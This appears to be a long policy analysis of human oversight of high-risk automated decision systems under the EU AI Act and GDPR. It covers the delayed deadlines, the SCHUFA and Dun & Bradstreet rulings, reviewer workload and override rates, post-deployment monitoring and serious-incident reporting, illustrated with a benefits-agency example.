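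The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and what harm they could suffer. It also describes how it will carry out human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The benefits agency would have to write down that refusals go out at midnight unless someone stops them, which might make a director reconsider. The agency then notifies the supervising authority of the results but does not have to wait for approval.

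The amendment made the assessment easier to complete. A deployer can now refer to, or copy from, the impact assessment it already made under data protection law. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to enforce the Act, must also develop a questionnaire template. These changes should save public bodies some duplicate work, but they may reuse an analysis of how they store personal data without checking whether the software wrongly refuses seasonal workers.

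### Adding a person does not remove the duties

The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 under which a high-risk system stays high-risk whether or not a person takes part in the decision, according to Data Protection Report (2026), a law-firm blog. The classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, and a human reviewer does not change that purpose. Software that recommends whether to refuse benefits would therefore still be high-risk, even if the provider presented it as an aid to a person who makes the final decision.

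The Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. If having a human reviewer took a system out of that class, a provider could supply an ineffective reviewer and so escape the duty to make the reviewer effective.

The Act exempts some systems that serve a listed purpose but pose no significant risk. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review, or prepares for an assessment. In the draft, the Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly. A tool that extracts information from CVs or schedules interviews can be exempt, but one that scores applicants' answers is high-risk. Any system that profiles people remains high-risk even if it meets one of the four conditions. Human involvement can be evidence that a task is narrow or preparatory.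 A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

Deployers can also become providers without intending to. If the benefits agency set up a general-purpose chatbot to sift claims, this high-risk use would give it the provider's duties, including the design duties in Article 14. Many agencies would struggle to meet those design duties because they cannot redesign a chatbot that another company runs.

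The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe themselves as non-binding and leave authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 June 2026. The guidelines deal only with classification, so a provider can use the May draft to find out whether it needs an effective override, but not what would count as one. The Commission left requirements such as oversight to later documents. Its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on high-risk requirements, on the duties of providers and deployers, and on the rights assessment as planned for 2026.

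### The new dates and the case for them

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), legislators separated the AI amendments from a larger package to finish them before the original deadline. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses were due to apply on 2 August.

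| System | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| New system for a listed use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| New system in a regulated product | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| Other existing system | Only after a significant design change | Only after a significant design change |

A system is "existing" if it is on the market or in service before the high-risk rules begin to apply to its category. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that other parts of the Act already apply. Bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and most of the remaining rules, including transparency rules, followed in August 2026.

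The main argument for the delay is that companies and authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council pointed to late technical standards and guidance, and to member states that had been slow to set up their supervising authorities. Until the standards arrived, each provider would have to work out for itself what effective oversight requires, perhaps at great expense, and might later have to redesign its product. Nobody would enforce the requirements where the authorities were missing. The legislators maintained that the changes would not lower the level of protection.

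That is hard to accept for the delay period. Someone whom a new system wrongly refuses in early 2027 is not protected by Articles 14, 26 or 27, although they would have been under the original law. Companies that prepared for August 2026 paid to comply early, and competitors that waited got sixteen more months.

The exemption for existing systems makes this worse. A provider that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design stays the same. A bank could buy a credit-scoring tool in 2029 that is exempt from Article 14 because another bank bought the same model in November 2027. This gives providers a reason to launch early and avoid improving the design later. Many AI products change often enough to lose the exemption anyway, but a cautious provider could become subject to the full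 set of duties because it redesigned a poor override.

The lack of standards is a good reason to delay Article 14, which concerns product design, but a weaker reason to delay Article 26. An agency does not need a European standard to give a case handler the authority to overturn a refusal, or to train them in how the software fails. The legislators could have kept the original date for those duties, at least for public bodies, but they postponed all three articles together.

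The amendment also changes which law sets the oversight rules for some products. By August 2027 the Commission must identify cases where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and in those cases it can limit the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14. The amendment also removes machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the separate machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, so a factory robot should still have comparable oversight rules.

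### Who writes the technical detail

Article 14 is about a page long, and an engineer designing a stop control will want more detail. The EU usually leaves such detail to European standards bodies. The Commission asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI, and their joint committee on AI has worked on the subject since 2021. Once the bodies finish a standard, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider that follows the standard complies with the parts of the law the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

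The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-1, which also covers logging and transparency. It was still in development in December 2025. According to Data Protection Report, three other drafts, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, were open for public comment by May 2026. Most of the rest, including prEN 18229-1, were still in preparation.

Providers may prove compliance without following the standards, but most will prefer the presumption of conformity that comes with following them. The committee will therefore greatly influence whether "effective" oversight requires a tested override or only written instructions in the manual. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on the standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the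 experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. Seven of its officials observe the committee without a vote, and they explain the law but do not draft the standards. The Commission had no documents showing whom the experts worked for. It argued that its final review provides the necessary control. About a dozen officials rehearsed that review in February 2025 by going through all the drafts.

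The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first, and in April 2026 asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). On 25 November, Anjinho found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, and suggested how to do so.

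The Commission's review can block a standard that falls short of the Act, but it is less suited to choosing between two acceptable versions. Suppose one draft requires a stop control that works within seconds and another requires a "timely" one. Both might be compatible with Article 14, and claimants' groups would want to know who argued for the "timely" wording.

### Spain's practical guide

Until the standard is ready, national authorities can offer their own advice. *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, explains Article 14 with two invented examples, an insulin pump and a system that awards aid to families. The guide is not binding, and AESIA plans to update it as standards and Commission guidelines appear.

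The guide is stricter than the Act on whether a person should validate each decision, the question that matters most to benefit applicants. AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. It advises against letting the system act first and leaving a person to reverse the result, because the effect on someone's rights may be hard to undo. In the aid example, a public official examines each application and validates the amount. This is close to the White Paper's rule for benefit refusals, but also covers awards. A Spanish agency could lawfully disregard the recommendation, though it might find that decision awkward to explain.

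AESIA also suggests that providers go beyond an on-screen warning about automation bias and build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The deployer switches it on in a test environment and watches whether staff notice. In the aid example, the system proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income, and the official has to mark it as wrong and enter the right range. The test would show an agency which kinds of mistake its staff miss. It may overstate how well they catch errors, though, since people who know they are being tested are likely to look harder than they would on an ordinary working day.

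The guide calls for a mechanism that deactivates the system immediately and a continuity plan to restore the service, whatever the system's level of autonomy. It also calls for a record of both the system's proposal and the person's final action. An agency that keeps such records can see if a handler has accepted 4,000 recommendations in a row, which may mean that the software is excellent or that the handler has stopped reading them before accepting.

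### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, chose a treaty. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. The convention binds only signatories that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

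Under the convention, each state must adopt "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks. States must also provide accessible remedies for human rights violations and consider whether some uses require a ban or a moratorium. The convention does not list what an overseer must be able to do, and it does not mention a stop control. The rules cover public authorities and companies that act for them. Each state can decide how to deal with other private companies and may exclude activities that protect national security.

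For a benefit applicant in Spain, the convention adds little to the AI Act's detailed duties once those duties apply. It could matter more outside the EU. A government there that ratified it would owe its citizens some form of oversight under international law, but would largely decide what form it takes.

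## When must a person check a decision, and what counts as a real check?

The AI Act requires people to confirm only one kind of output before anyone acts on it, which is a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as a camera network that picks a face out of a crowd. For other decisions with serious effects, the GDPR bans leaving them entirely to a machine, with three exceptions. Under two of these, the person affected has a right to human review, but only after the decision. In either case, the check is real only if the reviewer would notice a wrong output and could change it.

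### What each kind of check protects

Validation before an output takes effect can prevent harm. Review afterwards can provide a remedy, but harm may already have begun, and the person usually has to ask for the review. Suppose the benefits software wrongly recommends refusing 100 people. If case handlers read the files first and spot 60 of the errors, 40 people are wrongly refused. If the agency sends all the letters and relies on appeals, perhaps 20 people appeal and 18 win. The other 82 never get their money, and the 18 have waited weeks for it. These numbers are invented, but many people don't appeal in practice, some because they don't know they can and others because they assume the computer was right.

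One advantage of later review is that the applicant can take part, so an agency that validates every refusal still needs an appeal route for facts that are not on file. Validation also slows every case, including the ones the software got right, so it makes most sense where a later payment or apology could not repair the damage.

### Two people for one face

Article 14(5) of the AI Act bars deployers from acting on a remote biometric identification until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. In the European Commission's consolidated text, these people must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule covers systems that search a database for a match to someone's face or another physical trait, but not passport gates that only check whether travellers are who they claim to be. Like the rest of Article 14, it applies from December 2027.

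The word "separately" matters because two reviewers catch more errors when they work independently. If each misses one false match in five, both will miss only one in 25. If the second reviewer can see that a colleague has already approved the match, and trusts the colleague, the figure stays close to one in five. A blurred image can also mislead both of them in the same way. The extra check also increases the number of true matches rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects one true match in 20, the pair will reject almost one in ten.

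A recital of the Act lets one of the two reviewers be the person who operates the system, and suggests that automatic logs may be a sufficient record of both checks. This keeps the burden low, but an operator who has just seen the system report a match is not a fully independent reviewer.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate for the use in question. This exception could help a police officer on a night shift who has no trained colleague available, since a suspect can leave a station while the officer looks for one. But in these same areas, a false match can lead to arrest, detention or refusal at a border. The Act allows, but does not require, a parliament to address both concerns by exempting only urgent cases and requiring the second check before anything more than a brief stop.

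### The right to a human afterwards

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, and it covers simple rule-based software as well as AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A benefit refusal has legal effects, and a loan refusal is often significant enough. The EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

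A fully automated decision is lawful in three situations:

- It is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. These rights make part of the OECD's voluntary principle on challenging outputs enforceable. But the article does not expressly extend them to decisions that a law authorises. A benefits agency has no contract with applicants and would normally rely on such a law. Whether the applicant with the misfiled payment can insist on human intervention therefore depends largely on what that national law says. A GDPR recital also calls for human intervention in these cases, but a recital cannot create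 a duty by itself.

Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated. In their 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid it just by having a person click "approve". In their view, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The guidelines do not explain how an outsider could check whether a reviewer meets these conditions.

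### When the score is already the decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice decided a case in which the software and the human reviewer belonged to different companies. SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, calculates scores of how likely people are to repay their debts. After SCHUFA gave a loan applicant a poor score, the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score and erase data they believed was wrong. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

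The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly, so that it can include the result of a calculation. It accepted that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. To assess the effect on the applicant, it relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low.

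The Court was also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank were treated as making a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain anything, and the bank would have to explain a score without generally knowing how SCHUFA arrived at it. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which has the information. SCHUFA then needs one of the three exceptions, and the Court left it to the German court to examine whether German law provided one.

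The Court set no percentage for "strongly", so it is unclear how the test applies to a careful loan officer who reads every file and still follows an accurate score 98 times out of 100. The test concerns how much the score affects the outcome, so the officer's diligence may not change whether the score counts as a decision. This is defensible, because the applicant needs an explanation from the credit agency however careful the officer was. But it means that the agency can fall under Article 22 even when the bank carries out real checks.

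The same reasoning could apply to public services. If a company sells a benefits agency a fraud score, and the agency refuses nearly everyone above a certain number, the company may be making decisions under Article 22. The EDPS recommends something similar as good practice. When people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is operating autonomously and arrange oversight accordingly. The EDPS gives the example of a tool that Durham's police force in England introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool.

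### An explanation that the applicant can use

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on how an organisation must explain an automated decision. The case involved Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a poor result in an automated credit check. Under the GDPR, people who face automated decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the customer asked for it.

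The Court held that the credit agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that an agency could tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The benefit applicant, for example, might be told in one sentence that, without the wages recorded for March, the software would have recommended approval.

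Companies often respond to such requests by citing trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that does so must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right. National law may not exclude disclosure as a general rule. This is fair to both sides in principle, but a dispute over a €10 phone contract could take years.

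Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a person makes a decision with the help of AI. It covers most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, but not critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A benefits agency could not refuse an explanation just because a case handler signed the letter. But Article 86 gives no right to a new decision, and it applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An applicant may also have trouble relying on it before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

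| Rule | What triggers it | What the person gets | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | A remote biometric identification | Two human checks before anyone acts | Laws may exempt policing, migration, borders and asylum |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with serious effects | A ban, or human intervention and a chance to contest | Where a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards |
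| GDPR right of access | The same kind of decision | An intelligible explanation of the logic | Disputes over trade secrets take time |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A serious decision based on a listed high-risk system | An explanation of the AI system's role | No right to a new decision |

### Plans to loosen Article 22

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, would replace Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed only in the three situations. It would also change the contract exception so that a customer could no longer argue that an automated decision isn't "necessary" for a contract because an employee could have made it.

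The new wording drew the most criticism, although "allowed only if" and "forbidden unless" permit the same decisions when the list of exceptions is the same. AK Europa's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to abandon a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, complained of a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change to the contract exception could have more practical effect. A bank with plenty of loan officers could refuse applications automatically and offer human review only to customers who complain. Customers would keep their right to human intervention, but for many it would come after the refusal instead of before.

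Member states objected in the Council. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a letter in the German parliament's lobby register, called for automated decisions to be made easier and criticised the next version of the Council's text as practically the same as the current law.

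Some of the difference remained in May. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later compromise text, is again worded as a right, but a recital seems to keep the Commission's idea that a company may automate a decision a human could also take. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the draft mandate from June, includes the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision. It still limits them to contract and consent cases, so it would not help the benefit applicant.

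The Council of the EU announced its agreed negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament plans to settle its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), a German news report, and the two institutions will then negotiate. The current Article 22 applies until a new law takes effect.

### What "meaningful" and "effective" mean

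None of these rules defines a real check in much detail. The EDPS adds some detail, though it does not offer legal interpretation. It calls oversight "effective" if it has a real, positive influence on outcomes, and "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions and is more than a procedural formality.

The two definitions overlap heavily, and both depend on results. This sets a high standard but makes a single case hard to judge. A reviewer who studies a correct refusal for twenty minutes and then approves it has clearly done the job without improving the result. The definitions work better for an office's decisions over several months, because someone can compare the results with and without the reviewers.

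Drawing on earlier research, the EDPS also sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The system must give reviewers a way to intervene, and reviewers must have the information they need to evaluate its output. They must be free to override that output, and they must want to protect the people whose cases they handle.

Organisations often assume that the conditions already hold. The EDPS lists twelve assumptions that it considers flawed.

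| Assumption | Why it can fail |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | Real conditions vary; road markings, for instance, may be missing or damaged |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | It may lack any mechanism for doing so |
| Automation does not influence human judgment | A recommendation shapes the reviewer's view of the options |
| A decision isn't automated if a human supervises it | The human may accept the output because a computer produced it |
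| Reviewers have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences of overriding a system that turns out to be right |
| People and machines work better together | The result can combine human slowness with the inflexibility of software |
| Reviewers have a suitable way to override | Controls may be slow or unclear, and workloads too heavy |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | A plausible explanation can make people trust a wrong output |
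| Oversight can make up for a system's faults | Subtle errors escape even trained reviewers |
| Reviewers know what to do | Many organisations give no clear rules on when to intervene |
| Reviewers are able to do the task | People are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency |
| Reviewers have the right intentions | Performance targets may reward speed over accuracy |

The assumption that oversight can make up for a system's faults may be the most tempting for managers, because they can then buy a mediocre system and count on staff to correct it. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, made a number of unsafe or incorrect recommendations for cancer treatment. According to the EDPS, the providers relied on oncologists to catch the mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it. An organisation that expects its reviewers to catch everything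 also has less reason to test the system properly.

A deeper difficulty is that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983. She concluded that the human monitor can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and called the task "impossible". That is too pessimistic for benefit claims, because a case handler who can't recalculate a model with hundreds of factors can still phone an employer and ask about a payment. Reviewers are most useful when they can get information that the system doesn't have.

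The warning about explanations is compatible with the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which treats them as a protection, because people who check decisions use explanations differently from people affected by them. The EDPS cites an experiment in which clinicians chose worse treatments when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Similarly, if software recommends refusing a benefit and wrongly cites undeclared wages in March, a case handler may find this convincing, while the applicant will spot the error at once. So an agency should send the explanation to the applicant, but be careful about treating it as a safeguard when a case handler sees it.

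The EDPS illustrates most of the assumptions it lists with a failure, such as a fatal car crash or Australia's unlawful debt notices. These examples show that the assumptions can fail, but not how often. An agency can conclude that it needs evidence before it relies on its own reviewers, but not that those reviewers are useless.

### Sixty-three seconds

Time is the easiest condition to quantify. Suppose one reviewer at the benefits agency has to approve or reject 400 recommended refusals in a seven-hour day. That leaves 63 seconds for each case, or 56 if breaks and meetings take up 45 minutes.

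A minute can be enough for some tasks. The EDPS says it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows a traffic offence. Similarly, a reviewer can quickly confirm that an applicant is below the minimum age for a benefit. Checking the misfiled payment takes longer because someone has to call the employer. Suppose that takes ten minutes.

| Cases that need ten minutes | Time they take | Time left for each other case |
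|---|---|---|
| None | 0 minutes | 63 seconds |
| 10 of 400 | 100 minutes | 49 seconds |
| 20 of 400 | 200 minutes | 35 seconds |
| 40 of 400 | 400 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 42 of 400 | 420 minutes | None |

If one case in ten needs a phone call, a reviewer who makes all the calls has about three seconds for each of the remaining files. In practice the reviewer will make fewer calls, even if nobody intends it, because accepting the recommendation is the fastest way to clear the queue. The EDPS also cites research suggesting that time pressure makes automation bias worse.

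Reviewers can concentrate on the difficult cases only if they can find them, and the misfiled payment looks like ordinary undeclared income until someone asks about it. Software could flag conflicts between records, which would help with this kind of error but not with errors that nobody foresaw.

Spending ten minutes on every case would require ten reviewers instead of one, which might cancel out the savings that justified the software. The agency could instead use the software for fewer kinds of refusal, or have it approve clear claims without review so that reviewers can spend their time on refusals. But it can't keep one reviewer on 400 cases and present each refusal as a considered human decision.

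### Evidence of a real check

The easiest figure for agencies to produce is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. A very low rate may mean that the software is good or that the review is careless.

| In one day | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended refusals | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong recommendations | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects | 8 | 8 |
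| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrongful refusals that go out | 0 | 72 |

The two reviewers have identical override rates, although the one in Office A catches every error and the one in Office B misses nine out of ten. A higher rate would not show that a reviewer catches errors either. If the reviewer in Office B rejected 80 recommendations at random, the override rate would be 20%, the same as the share of recommendations that are wrong. On average, only 16 of those 80 would be errors, and the other 64 would be correct refusals.

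A third possible cause of a low override rate is that managers don't want overrides, in which case the rate mostly measures whether staff obey them. The EDPS reports that some local managers in Poland discouraged or prohibited staff from overriding a system that sorted job seekers into categories.

To tell Office A from Office B, someone has to find out how many of the approved refusals were wrong. The agency could draw 50 of them at random and give them to an experienced official who can't see what the software recommended. That official should find no errors in Office A's sample and about nine in Office B's. Checking 50 files would take roughly a day at ten minutes each. Planting deliberate errors in a test environment, as Spain's AI supervisor suggests, is a similar test, with the advantage that the agency already knows the right answers. A blind sample is better at revealing mistakes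 that nobody thought to plant.

Records of the time spent on each case also help to explain the result, mainly through the pattern they show. A reviewer who spends 40 seconds on some files and 15 minutes on others is probably responding to what is in them, while 400 approvals at nearly equal intervals suggest that the reviewer isn't reading the files. An average would not show this difference. Long times can also mislead, since a file may stay open while the reviewer is at lunch.

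Access logs can show whether the reviewer opened the payroll record or saw only the software's summary of it. They can't prove that the reviewer read the record, but a reviewer who never opened it could not have noticed the wrong month. If the screen shows only a score and an "approve" button, an inspector has little need for the logs, because the reviewer had no way to open the record from there.

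Authority to refuse is harder to measure, because a job description may grant a power that reviewers are afraid to use. An inspector could compare the work involved in approving and rejecting a recommendation. If approval takes one click, while rejection takes a written justification and a manager's signature, the agency has made it easier to agree. The inspector could also ask reviewers about the last recommendation they rejected and what happened next, since a reviewer who was reprimanded has less authority than the job description suggests.

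In law, the override rate can help to show whether software has a decisive role in a decision. In the SCHUFA case, banks refused almost everyone with a poor score, which helped to show that the score had such a role. An agency whose staff nearly always follow the software should therefore consider whether Article 22 applies to the software's output, even if a blind sample shows that the staff are careful.

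Applicants can't collect any of this evidence because they see only a letter. The GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply, so the agency has to keep the logs and draw the samples. Without them, the agency would struggle to show a court that a person decided the claim in those 63 seconds.

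## What does monitoring a system in use involve?

When a system is in use, an overseer monitors individual outputs as they appear, and the organisation monitors patterns across thousands of them, such as error rates for different groups, changes over time and complaints. Some violations of rights, especially indirect discrimination, are usually visible only in these patterns. The AI Act will require deployers and providers to monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents, but it does not itself require a deployer to compare how its system treats different groups.

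### What a single file doesn't show

Suppose the benefits agency decides 10,000 claims a year with its software and gets 200 of them wrong, an error rate of 2%. Seasonal workers make 1,000 of the claims and receive 110 of the wrong decisions, while the other 9,000 applicants receive 90. A seasonal worker is therefore eleven times as likely as anyone else to get a wrong decision. But a case handler who reads 50 files a week will find only about one error among them, and it is almost as likely to concern another applicant as a seasonal worker, because there are so many more of the others. The handler would see no sign in a week's files of a problem with seasonal workers.

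Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good justification. EU law does not protect seasonal workers as such, but if most of them belong to one ethnic minority, the agency may be discriminating indirectly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives similar examples. A lending model that uses postcodes keeps rejecting applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. A system that decides where to cut electricity relies on a stand-in for household income, so poor areas repeatedly lose power. Another system ranks water pipes for replacement using a variable that correlates with a neighbourhood's ethnic make-up. In this last case, people wait longer for safe water without receiving a decision they could appeal, and the reason becomes visible only when someone maps the delays.

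Refusal rates are the easiest to compare between groups, but a high rate may only mean that fewer people in a group qualify. Error rates are more informative, but the agency has to recheck enough files from each group to measure them. If it draws 50 files at random, about five will belong to seasonal workers, too few to estimate their error rate. If it draws 200 from each group, it should find about 22 errors among the seasonal workers and two among the rest.

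To detect drift, the agency compares the same figures over time. If employers switch to a new payroll format, for example, the software may become less accurate even though nobody has changed it. Complaints are easy to collect and can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. However, a group that rarely complains may be badly informed rather than well treated.

In many offices, an analyst produces the monthly figures and a director decides what to do about the software, so the figures can protect people only if the director reads them.

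### Logs, monitoring and suspension

The AI Act's chain of duties starts with logging, and the European Commission's *Article 12* text requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people recognise when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by both provider and deployer. The text sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

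The Act does not specify what software used in benefits cases must log, so a provider might record the software's recommendation but not the case handler's final decision.

Under *Article 26*, deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for a benefit dispute, because the agency could delete the record of how the software reached its recommendation while the applicant is still waiting for a hearing. Applicants can argue that the system's purpose calls for a longer period, but an agency that considers only the six-month minimum will delete the logs too early.

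The deployer must also monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use. For example, the AI Act clearly requires the agency to compare error rates between groups every quarter only if the instructions include that comparison, although equality law forbids discrimination either way. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

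If a deployer has "reason to consider" that a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, without undue delay. This threshold is fairly low because the agency does not have to prove that the software caused harm, so the figures for seasonal workers would probably be enough. It is less clear whether the agency could suspend the software only for seasonal workers, because the Act mentions only suspending the use of the system.

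### What the provider can see

A software company with 30 customers can see that refusals are rising for all of them, while a single agency might take the rise for a local quirk. The European Commission's *Article 72* text therefore requires providers to collect and analyse data on their systems' performance throughout the systems' lifetime, and to use it to check that the systems still meet the Act's requirements. Where relevant, providers must also study how a system interacts with other AI systems. The European Commission's *Recital 155* text adds that this monitoring is especially important for systems that keep learning after sale.

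The weak point in monitoring is the supply of data. Under Article 72, deployers "may" provide it, and under Article 26 they inform providers only "where relevant". A provider whose customers send no data will learn about faults from complaints, so it would do better to write data sharing into its contracts.

Each provider has to draw up a monitoring plan. The Act originally told the Commission to adopt a harmonised template. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for listed uses begin. The legislators wanted to let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. As a result, two companies selling similar benefits software may measure different things, which would make it hard for an authority to compare them.

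### Reporting a serious incident

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

| What happens | Who acts | Deadline | Who must hear of it |
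|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the system may present a risk | Deployer | Without undue delay, and suspends use | Provider or distributor; market surveillance authority |
| Deployer identifies a serious incident | Deployer | Immediately | Provider first, then importer or distributor and authority |
| Serious incident in general | Provider | 15 days | Authority of the country where it happened |
| Someone dies | Provider | 10 days | Same authority |
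| Critical infrastructure fails, or a breach is widespread | Provider | 2 days | Same authority |
| Authority receives a report | Authority | Immediately | Commission; for breaches of rights, also the national rights bodies |

The provider's deadlines are the latest it can report, and they run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider has to report as soon as it establishes a link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. It can send an incomplete report first. A "widespread" breach is, roughly, one that harms people in several member states, such as when the same recruitment software rejects women in three countries at once. In its draft guidance, the European Commission interprets "immediately", for deployers, as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over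 the provider's duties.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the causes before telling the authorities. For example, the benefits software company could not overwrite the faulty payroll-matching code before telling them. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

Some providers report to the Commission's AI Office instead. Under the 2026 amendment, this applies to many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office then passes the information to the authority in the provider's country.

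The amendment postponed the rules on logs and deployers but did not change the incident rules, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an online copy of the provision, still gives 2 August 2026 as their starting date. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is probably little to report under the article before then. The exemption for existing systems also covers monitoring and reporting, so an exempt system could discriminate for years without its provider having to file an incident report.

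### When does a breach of rights count?

Under the Commission's draft, providers would have to report breaches of fundamental rights only if they "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". Read literally, the definition of a serious incident would cover every breach, however small, because it uses the word "serious" for harm to health, infrastructure, property and the environment, but not for breaches of fundamental rights. The draft's examples of reportable breaches are a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, a credit system that excludes people with names from a certain region, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds.

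The Commission argues that Article 73 covers only serious incidents, and that authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that need no action. This worry is reasonable, because a large agency makes thousands of mistakes a year, and an authority that received a report of each one would read few of them. But the test combines gravity with scale, and a wrongful refusal that makes one family homeless is grave without being large-scale. Elsewhere the same draft illustrates indirect harm with a single person who loses a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged them as unreliable, so the Commission doesn't seem to have fully settled whether harm must be large-scale.

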